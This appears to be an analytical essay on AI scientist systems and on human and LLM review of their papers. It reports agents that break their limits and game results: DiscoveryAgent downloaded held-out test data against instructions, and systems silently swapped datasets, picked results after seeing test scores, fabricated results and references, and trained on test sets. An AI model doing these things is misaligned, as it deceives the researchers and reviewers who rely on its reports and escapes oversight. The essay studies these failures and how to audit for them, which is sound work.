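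Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, openly describe how they chose which papers to submit. The system proposed about forty ideas in two batches, the second after they changed the prompt to favour real-world applications. They picked three ideas, ran the whole pipeline several times on each with different random seeds, read the manuscripts, and submitted the best one for each idea. Nobody edited the code, results, figures or text of those three papers. Yamada and colleagues compare themselves to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived review, not how often it would.

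*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a later account in *Nature* by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), reports that when choosing the papers, the team considered whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Experts had therefore already screened the papers for a kind of flaw that can't be seen in a PDF.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* reports that the other two fell short, one with scores of 3, 7 and 4 and the other with three 3s. One reviewer gave an unsuccessful paper a 7, which was also the successful paper's highest score.

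The team had arranged in advance to withdraw any paper that succeeded, because the field had not decided whether to publish AI-generated papers alongside human ones. The organisers therefore never did a meta-review, the final check in which they could have overruled the scores. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper, but Lu and colleagues report that they would very probably have accepted it.

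The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference that year. At that rate, about two of every three ordinary submissions would be accepted, so one out of three is slightly below average. If each paper had only half the usual chance, at least one of the three would still be accepted 73% of the time. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student could match this record.

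### What the workshop reviewers missed

The successful paper was about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained a small LSTM, a type of neural network, to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as 3 + 5. It added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representations from one symbol to the next. The penalty didn't help, and the paper reported this as a negative result.

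After generating the papers, Yamada and colleagues reviewed the text and code themselves and found that the paper misdescribed its method. A reader would think the penalty acted on the LSTM's hidden states, but the code applied it to the input embeddings, an earlier stage of the network. A workshop reviewer, who had no reason to doubt the description, summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden state and scored the paper 7, with a confidence of 4 out of 5.

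They also found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true share was probably higher. With single-digit numbers and two operators, the code can generate only 162 different expressions. If it makes 1,000 random draws for training, the chance that a given test expression is among them is 1 − (161/162)^1000, or 99.8%. The 57% figure is what one gets by counting each repeated test expression only once. A network could do well on this test by memorizing the answers, so it is a poor test of generalization.

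A variant of the network with an attention mechanism had scored 100% on the test. When the team replaced the numbers 1 to 9 with 10 to 19, its accuracy fell to 56%, and the plain LSTM's fell from 85% to zero.

Other mistakes were visible in the PDF. A caption misinterpreted the validation loss, one figure contradicted the text, and the paper cited a 2016 textbook for the LSTM instead of the 1997 article that introduced it. The reviewers asked for a clearer motivation, tests on other architectures and a wider range of tasks. These requests are sensible, but a careful reader could make them without opening the code. The overlap does not appear in the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reproduce or in their summary of all three.

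One of the unsuccessful papers, on mislabelled training data, had more obvious faults. It discussed how well certain remedies worked and cited a figure that showed no results for them. It also described a learning-rate schedule different from the one in the code.

Yamada and colleagues concluded that none of the three papers met the standards of the main ICLR conference. They still called the successful paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop. That seems generous, because its test could hardly support any conclusion about generalization.

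### The automated reviewer in the *Nature* paper

Human review is too slow for comparing hundreds of papers, so Lu and colleagues built an LLM reviewer that follows the NeurIPS guidelines. The model reads the PDF, writes five independent reviews, then acts as an area chair and combines them into a decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions on past ICLR submissions with the actual decisions, and used the agreement between the two NeurIPS 2021 committees as the human benchmark.

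| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees (NeurIPS 2021) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| LLM reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| LLM reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the LLM reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. This is right for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, though they note that the ICLR and NeurIPS papers are different samples. The results on the 2025 papers matter most because the model could not have seen the decisions on them during training.

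However, the human committees were strict and the LLM reviewer is lenient, and leniency is a disadvantage when most of the papers are weak. If ten out of a hundred AI-generated papers deserved acceptance, the LLM reviewer, at the error rates for 2025, would accept about eight of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, so only 15% of its acceptances would be deserved. The human committees would accept about five good papers and 15 bad ones, so the share deserved would be higher but still only 24%.

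Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to show that better models write better papers. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517), although each point on their graph averages only three or six papers. With recent models, the average paper approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper.

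Papers from stronger models are probably better, but stronger models also write more persuasively, and running more experiments gives a system more chances to find a flattering result. An LLM reviewer that sees only the PDF could reward both the persuasive writing and the flattering result, so the trend in scores is weaker evidence about a paper's soundness than about its overall quality.

### Carl and Zochi

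Two startups reported acceptances in the same year. One of them, the Autoscience Institute, submitted four papers by its system Carl to ICLR 2025 workshops and had three accepted, according to Buntz's *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl...* (2025). A workshop later accepted a full-length paper too, and Autoscience said people had edited only its citations and formatting.

Sakana AI, a competitor, gives a less flattering account of what appears to be the earlier work, in a footnote that does not name Carl. Sakana says the papers were in a "Tiny Papers" track with lower requirements, and that people wrote the related-work section and polished the language. It also says reviewers on average recommended rejecting the papers, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted them.

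Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a more selective review in 2025 with a paper in the main proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions to the main conference, or about 20%. Intology's announcement, *zochi publishes a paper*, reports a meta-review score of 4, in the top 8.2% of submissions. People chose the general topic, made the figures, fixed the formatting and minor writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the replies to reviewers without the system's help.

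| System | Accepted | Selection before submission | Human work on the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 1 of 3 (workshop) | Three of about forty ideas, then the best of several manuscripts for each | None on the content |
| Carl | 3 of 4 (workshops), later one full-length workshop paper | Not stated | Citations and formatting, and perhaps more on the earlier papers |
| Zochi | 1 of 1 (ACL main conference) | Not stated | Figures, formatting, verification, replies to reviewers |

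Zochi's result is the strongest of the three, because the venue was selective and human reviewers liked the paper. But one acceptance from one submission doesn't show how often Zochi's papers would be accepted. Intology says it submitted only this paper because it considered it valuable enough, which implies that there were others. Autoscience's founder told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read.

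### Agents4Science, a conference for papers led by AI

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, comes closest to a direct test of the NeurIPS criteria on AI-generated research. Each paper's main contributor had to be an AI system, serving as sole first author, while people could advise and check. Authors filled in a checklist adapted from the NeurIPS one and a second checklist on how much of the work AI had done. Reviewers followed the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. Review took a single round with no author response, according to Agents4Science.

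Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLM reviewers, running on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each of the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0, without seeing the LLM reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

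The three LLM reviewers differed widely, even though they all had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on past ICLR papers to match human scores.

| LLM reviewer | Mean score, 253 papers | Mean distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The gap between the most and least generous reviewer was almost two points, which on the NeurIPS scale separates a paper with technical flaws from a borderline accept. The average correlation between pairs of LLM reviewers was 0.48, so they agreed moderately on which papers were better but much less on how good they were. Because the threshold applied to the average score, a 6 from Gemini could get a paper past it even when the other two reviewers each gave a 3, a borderline reject.

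The human experts' scores differed from Gemini's by a mean of 2.73 on a scale that only goes up to 6. Unless the experts often scored higher than Gemini, which seems unlikely, their average for the 79 papers was at most about 3.3. The organisers had selected these papers for their high LLM scores, which favours papers that the LLM reviewers overrated and so widens the gap. No human expert assessed the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good ones the LLM reviewers turned away.

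In their written reviews using these criteria, the LLM reviewers were good at finding contradictions within a paper. All three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its content about which gene was the best biomarker. One reviewer caught a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

Gemini called another submission a "groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless". NeurIPS defines its top score in nearly the same words, so the model seems to have been completing the rubric instead of assessing the work. The human expert on the same paper saw incomplete results across its three datasets and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the positive ones, but could not tell which from the PDF.

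### References and human involvement at Agents4Science

The organisers also ran an automatic check that searched the web for each reference's title and other details. It flagged nothing in 111 papers, about 44% of the total, but found no match for at least one reference in each of the other 142. Some of the unmatched references may exist but be hard to find, and a real reference may still not support the sentence that cites it. Even so, most authors had apparently not looked up every item in their bibliography, although they knew that AI had written it.

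Conventional conferences have the same problem on a smaller scale. ACL (2026) found that more than 100 papers accepted for its 2026 meeting after full review cited non-existent literature, and human experts confirmed each case. Reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier.

Authors reported AI's share of the work at four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that better work tended to have more human involvement.

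They may be right, but the numbers are small. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and seven acceptances, compared with about eleven acceptances if success had been proportional. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The share of papers with a majority AI contribution at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%). People may also have put more of their own effort into projects that already looked promising.

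Bianchi and colleagues do not analyse whether authors answered the adapted NeurIPS checklist truthfully, which would have been the most useful result for judging the checklist. Others could still attempt this analysis. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* makes every submission public with its scores, including the rejected ones, so we know how many papers were submitted but not how many drafts and experiments were behind each one.

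### MLReplicate and the gap between automated and human review

Agents4Science left open how much of the difference between human and LLM reviewers came from which papers people chose to submit. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) controlled the inputs by turning eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 into standard task descriptions and giving each to six AI scientist systems. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing. People then corrected formatting and citations in the other 45 manuscripts but did not change the scientific content.

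Eight manuscripts were too short to review. The other 37 went to the automated review pipeline of a conference on AI scientists, which accepted ten. Five of the ten came from one system, Agent Laboratory, and none from The AI Scientist-v2. Three human experts then reviewed each of the ten. The experts' average rating for each system fell between borderline reject and reject, and 59% of their evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

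The automated and human overall ratings correlated at only 0.29. The correlations were higher for soundness (0.77) and significance (0.84), which suggests that the automated reviewers could rank papers on these qualities even though they scored them too high. But with ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the soundness correlation is wide, from about 0.27 to 0.94.

Two features of the design make the systems look worse. Gaddipati and colleagues told the human experts that every paper was AI-generated to discourage charitable readings, but this may have encouraged uncharitable ones. The systems also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what a system can do at the end of 2026.

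The result for CycleResearcher is more troubling, and a newer model would not fix the problem. The system runs no experiments and only writes text, so any new experimental results in its papers are made up. Yet the human experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate of any system, and rated it marginally better than the others. This may be partly because some of the eight topics called for position papers with no experiments. But it also seems that experienced reviewers could not reliably tell invented results from real ones, even when they were warned that the papers were AI-generated and asked directly about hallucination. In a shadow evaluation, the researchers who originally worked on the question do the grading, and they might have noticed more.

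### Newer papers and newer reviewers

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a Google Cloud system of the same name on 107 research problems from recent papers at leading venues. The system beat the best published human result on 86 of them. They report that an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer accepted 91.9% of the system's papers and that a stricter one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, accepted 72.1%. The reviewers also gave these papers higher average ratings than they gave papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

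The comparison with accepted human papers improves on earlier tests because it shows how lenient each automated reviewer is. The number of attempts is also public. The acceptance rates match 79 and 62 of 86 papers, which suggests that they exclude the 21 problems on which the system did not beat the human result. Counting those as failures would lower the rates to 74% and 58%, still far above what any earlier system achieved.

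Beating published results is evidence of progress that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. The acceptance rates are harder to interpret because only automated reviewers produced them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) similarly warns, in discussing fabricated papers, that acceptance by an AI reviewer is not an observed conference acceptance rate. Human reviewers might like the ScientistTwo papers just as much, but the MLReplicate experts disagreed sharply with the automated pipeline. An open test at a main conference would be difficult to arrange. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers.

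Human editors have begun to test authors as well as papers. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), published in September by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported on suspected AI-written submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The editor-in-chief asked the authors basic questions, and they could not answer. The article's examples of such questions include what a symbol stands for and which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. Someone who had run the experiments could answer these without preparation. Agents4Science gave reviewers no opportunity to ask such questions, and at ACL, Intology's staff, not Zochi, replied to the reviewers.

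## Experiments in which the flaws were known

Workshop reviewers missed the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist-v2's paper, and this was discovered only because the system's developers later read the code. For most papers that go through real review, nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws themselves, or by designing a project so that a particular flaw would leave visible evidence.

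Luo and colleagues looked for four faults in two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever metric looks best, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. They then measured how well an auditor could detect the same faults from the finished paper, with and without the code and trace logs.

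### A task invented for the purpose

Existing benchmarks would have made the results hard to interpret. Language models have read about most public datasets during training, so a high score may come from memory. A system that picks an easy dataset may also be picking it because it is famous, as many human researchers do.

Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels the row "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". Other conditions concern whether a count is odd or even, or which shape comes first. The AI scientist system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled examples, test the method and write a paper.

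Because the researchers made the data, they could set the difficulty of each dataset and the highest score an honest method could reach. The drawback is that the task has no literature, so the tests cannot show how the systems behave in a field with established benchmarks and customs.

### Choosing benchmarks

For the first test, Luo and colleagues built 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and gave them random five-letter names to hide the difficulty. They shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. Each name had a made-up "state of the art" score next to it, which was higher for easier datasets.

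Agent Laboratory chose benchmarks in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. Random selection would produce that set about once in 4,845 tries. When the researchers removed the scores, the figure was still 79.6%. The system did not show the suspected fault, a preference for easy datasets, but it had no good basis for its choice either. The choice is easier to defend without the scores, when the system had little information except meaningless names, though it could have opened the files.

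The AI Scientist-v2 did favour easy datasets. Without the scores, its choices were spread fairly evenly over the five levels of difficulty, with 18.0% at the easiest. With the scores, that share rose to 47.1%. The instructions may have contributed, since they asked it to justify its choices partly by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths".

Both systems made these choices before running any experiments. The test could not have caught a system that tries all 20 datasets and reports the four on which its method did best.

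### Looking for leaked test data

In the second test, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets, and in half of the runs they did the same to the training set. The predictions of a method that has learned the true rule perfectly will differ from every flipped label, so its test accuracy should be about 80% or 70%. A score well above that suggests the method had access to the test labels.

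Each system completed 20 runs. One of Agent Laboratory's scores, 71.0%, was slightly above the 70% ceiling. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded it five times, with three scores of 100%, one of 97.5% and one of 80.3%.

The code showed that neither system had trained on the test data. In those six runs, and in one other by Agent Laboratory, the system had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory did this to speed up training or prototyping. Neither of its two papers disclosed the change, nor did some of The AI Scientist-v2's papers.

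The flipped labels are about as bad for a reader as leakage, because the paper reports 100% on a named benchmark that the system never ran as supplied. A reviewer who did not know about the flipped labels would have no particular reason to doubt the score.

The test can also miss leakage, because a weak method could gain ten points from leaked labels and still score below the ceiling. Several of Agent Laboratory's methods scored around 50%, no better than guessing.

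### Choosing a metric

To find out whether the systems report whichever metric flatters them, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that were equally reasonable but gave different scores. They defined shape-weighted accuracy as

(total weight of correctly classified rows) / (total weight of all rows)

where a row's weight is the number of different shapes in it. Colour-weighted accuracy is the same with colours. They then flipped 30% of the test labels on the rows with the most shapes, which lowers the first metric more, or on the rows with the most colours, which lowers the second. With a simple baseline, the first kind of noise gave 68.0% for the shape metric and 71.5% for the colour metric. The second gave 66.6% and 61.6%.

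Agent Laboratory's choice of which metrics to report depended mostly on the order in which the instructions listed them. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour metric would have looked better. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, which looked better, but three runs are too few to show that it tends to choose the more flattering metric.

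The AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both metrics, but in 16 of its 40 runs it reported neither and instead used F1, training loss or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system chose metrics to make its results look good, but the choices were still arbitrary. A reader who saw only one metric in a paper would not learn that the assignment had included a second.

### Selecting results after seeing the test scores

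The last test examined a step in both systems in which a language model compares finished experiments and picks one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects. In each set, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. The researchers recorded which experiment the system picked. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation result had the worst test result, and had the system pick again.

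If a system ignored test scores, as standard practice requires, its choices would stay the same. They changed a great deal.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
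| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never picked the fifth experiment with the original scores, but picked it about half the time once that experiment had the best test score. This is the clearest fault of the four, and it produces the inflated results described earlier. Avoiding an experiment that does well in validation but badly on the test is partly excusable, since that pattern can indicate a bug, but it is harder to excuse choosing one that did badly on everything except the test.

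A reviewer could sometimes notice this by comparing validation and test scores, if the paper reported both. In the leakage runs, The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither training nor validation accuracy in its 20 projects, and Agent Laboratory reported validation accuracy in 12 of 20. Providing these numbers would take authors almost no extra work.

### Auditing with and without the logs

For the detection experiment, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. When the systems had not produced a fault often enough, the researchers added it by hand. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with separate instructions for each fault. It judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from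 the paper, trace logs and code.

| Fault | Paper only: flawed projects flagged | Paper only: clean projects flagged | With logs and code: flawed projects flagged | With logs and code: clean projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
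| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Luo and colleagues also report F1, a score that combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of flagged projects that really are flawed, and *recall* is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

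F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the logs, the auditor flagged about 78 of every 100 flawed projects and 30 of every 100 clean ones. This gave it a precision of 72% (78/108), a recall of 78% and an F1 of 0.75. With only the paper, its F1 was 0.48. An auditor that flagged every project would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.67, so the accuracy figures are a better guide here to how much the logs helped.

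These results are evidence against relying on a soundness score based on a PDF. In one respect they even overstate what a conference reviewer could detect from the PDF, because the auditor, unlike a reviewer, knew which fault to look for and had the original task description, including the list of available benchmarks. That list may explain why the paper-only auditor was best at detecting faults in benchmark choice.

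In another respect, the comparison is harsh on reviewers who saw only the paper. Luo and colleagues describe planting leaks in the code and logs, and do not mention changing the paper. If the PDF stayed the same, no reader could have found those leaks in it, and the 51% partly reflects how the researchers built the test. The test is realistic for bugs that leave no trace in the text, but many flaws are visible on the page, so the 51% does not measure reviewers' accuracy on flaws in general.

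The auditor was also a fairly small model from 2025, and the experiment included no human reviewers. The projects came from two systems running on models from the same period. Since the auditor received the logs and code together, we can't tell how much each contributed. This matters for NeurIPS because it already encourages authors to upload code but does not ask for logs.

Even with all the materials, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of clean projects. Suppose 20 of 100 submissions have one of these faults. The auditor would flag about 16 of them and 24 clean papers, so only 40% of its flags would be correct. A conference could use it to choose papers for closer review, but not to reject them. Luo and colleagues recommend that venues require logs and code for AI-generated research.

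### Audits with the models of 2026

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) ran the closest repeat with newer models in *DiscoveryAgent*, which presents a research system of the same name that records every step in an organised set of checkpoints. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project on classifying variable stars, altered 25 to inflate the results, and asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered ones. The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the project record but 0.268 with only the report, so it must have missed most of the alterations when it lacked the record.

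The higher score does not mean that newer models have solved the problem Luo and colleagues posed. An auditor can find an inflated number by checking it against the record. Post-hoc selection is harder to find because every number in the paper may match the record, so the auditor has to recognise that the procedure was wrong.

Queen and colleagues also audited two other systems and found that auditors can miss problems even when the log is complete. In one case, the altered report left out a warning that the system had used the same validation data to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was in the log, scattered over several experiments. The developers have an interest in showing that their own system keeps better records, but the example is plausible. A venue that asked for logs would gain little from a folder of a thousand unsorted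 files.

Eight human reviewers then had an hour to find errors planted in an AI-generated paper. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record and an AI assistant that could search it. The first group found one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 each, while the second group averaged 3.5. The sample is tiny, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the record from that of the assistant. But the first group's result suggests that giving busy reviewers the code does little by itself to help them find errors.

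One of these assistants found a real fault. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data for a protein benchmark, despite instructions not to, and was using predictions derived from it. The researchers found the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with stricter controls. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet.

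Luo and colleagues found that neither 2025 system trained on test data, but this finding doesn't carry over to newer agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that some agents trained on the test set in PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve a small language model. The 2025 systems had nothing to download because their symbol task was invented, while the 2026 agents worked on public benchmarks. However, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and code from two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

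Human research projects also have data leaks that only the code reveals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals, includes a case in which an AI reviewer suspected that a network had been trained on test data. The manuscript didn't give enough information to tell. An expert confirmed the leak by checking the code, and also found a bug that the AI reviewer had missed, in which test scores were used to select a model.

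False alarms are still a problem for automated auditors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an auditor that read scientific code several times flagged 87.7% of the defective programs, but also 68.7% of the correct ones. The model that wrote the code raised fewer false alarms when it audited it, but its detection rate was 46.9 percentage points lower. A system that checks its own work may therefore give users unwarranted confidence.

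### The checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

NeurIPS had already tried a language model on a more modest task in 2024. Authors could submit a draft and its completed checklist to an assistant based on GPT-4, which compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) reports 234 submissions to the assistant. Only the authors saw the feedback, and it had no effect on review.

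Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Asked what they would change, 14 said they would justify their checklist answers more fully, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. The most common complaints were that the feedback was inaccurate (20 of 52 comments) or too strict (14). The complaint about strictness is understandable, since the assistant recommended improvements to between eight and thirteen of the fifteen answers on every checklist.

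In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper twice, they had rewritten at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on error bars from "no" to "yes". Some of these changes probably made the papers more informative, but the assistant could not check whether an added detail was true. In a separate test, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors could raise the assistant's scores on 14 of the 15 questions without improving the paper.

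The model is now old. A current model would make fewer mistakes when reading a paper, but it still could not check the answers against the experiments.

### Judging soundness from a research plan

Logs and code help only if the auditor can recognise a bad experiment. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on research plans, which contain all the relevant information. They used a language model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from each of 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. They counted a plan as sound if reviewers had given the paper an average soundness score of at least 3 out of 4 (641 plans), and as unsound if the average was 2 or lower (458 plans).

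Twelve models then classified the plans. On average they approved 91.8% of the sound plans, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4 did best, approving 35.4% of the unsound plans and 74.6% of the sound ones.

Telling the models to assume that a plan was unsound unless it was clearly strong mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. The approval rate fell to 19.9% for unsound plans, but it also fell to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every plan. A conference that used such a model could change its acceptance rate greatly by changing one sentence in the prompt.

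The labels may be unreliable because the ICLR reviewers had seen the results and may have judged the plans by how well they turned out. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers labeled unsound. The models had difficulty with subtler flaws, but they did respond to obvious ones. When Ho and colleagues paired 100 sound hypotheses with experiments that plainly could not test them, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

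In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a different design and found that newer models do better. They took experiments from prominent conference papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The typical edit changed 2% of a plan of about 1,050 words. A model saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. It got credit only if it was right in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well.

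Reviewers don't normally have a sound version of the paper to compare with. When the models scored each plan separately, Opus 5 scored the original higher than the flawed version only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These numbers somewhat understate the models' ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed the easiest pairs, and human validators found no clear flaw in about 14% of the remaining pairs.

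In their explanations, the models often identified the flaw but excused it because the procedure was common in the field or because the plan described it in detail. One model preferred a design with a leak partly because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". An LLM reviewer that is too literal in following NeurIPS's advice to reward openness will give credit for a clear description of an invalid experiment.

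### Finding the right objections

A useful reviewer also has to say what is wrong with a paper. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) defines a good objection as one that is both *sound*, meaning it rests on correct premises, and *substantive*, meaning it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold. A request for one more dataset may be sound but not substantive. A complaint that the paper lacks a baseline it actually includes is neither.

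One study collected 23,215 objections to 989 ICLR submissions, about 62% from human reviews and the rest from a language model, and used GPT-5.4 to grade them. GPT-5.4 graded 27.1% as both sound and significant, 27.9% as sound but minor, and the remaining 45.0% as resting on wrong or doubtful premises. Its grades had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human experts, whose own grades had a correlation of 0.60 with one another. That is only moderate agreement, so even specialists often differ on whether an objection is a good one.

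Ryu and colleagues then trained a small model, PaperCritic, to produce objections that met both conditions and covered those already known to be good.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic (4 billion parameters) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

Opus 5 found nearly three-quarters of the known good objections, but about seven in ten of its own objections were wrong or minor, so an area chair who relied on its reviews would have to filter out most of its objections. PaperCritic raised fewer bad objections but also missed more good ones. It kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to score well with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

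People and models raised all the known objections by reading papers, so a model could find every one and still miss a fault that appears only in the logs. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested three 2026 agents on complete research projects, likewise warns that the agents' papers can look competitive to a reviewer who sees only the manuscript.

### Do LLM reviewers favour machine-written papers?

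Language-model reviewers may favor papers written by language models. In *LLM-REVAL*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an LLM-based system write a paper on the same keywords as each one. The latest version of the study uses three LLM reviewers from 2026, all of which preferred the machine-written papers.

| LLM reviewer | Mean score, human papers | Mean score, LLM papers | Human papers accepted | LLM papers accepted |
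|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in score are modest, but they had a large effect on decisions because many papers were close to the acceptance threshold of 6. The more serious problem is that the machine-written papers were not based on experiments. To save money, Li and colleagues had the system predict its results instead, and capped the predicted gains at those in the matching human paper. On scores that depend on soundness, the LLM reviewers thus rated invented results above real ones.

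Li and colleagues picked the 15 pairs in which the LLM reviewers had most strongly favoured the machine-written paper, and had two annotators compare each pair without knowing who wrote what. The annotators chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. With only 30 judgements, this split could easily arise by chance, and pairs chosen because the LLM reviewers' preference was extreme will tend to show people disagreeing with them. The result is good evidence that people don't share the LLM reviewers' strong preference in these cases, but weak evidence that they prefer human papers.

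Part of the preference may be for style. When a language model reworded 40% of a human paper without changing its results, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. *BadScientist* (2025) reports a more extreme failure, in which LLM reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%, often despite noticing problems.

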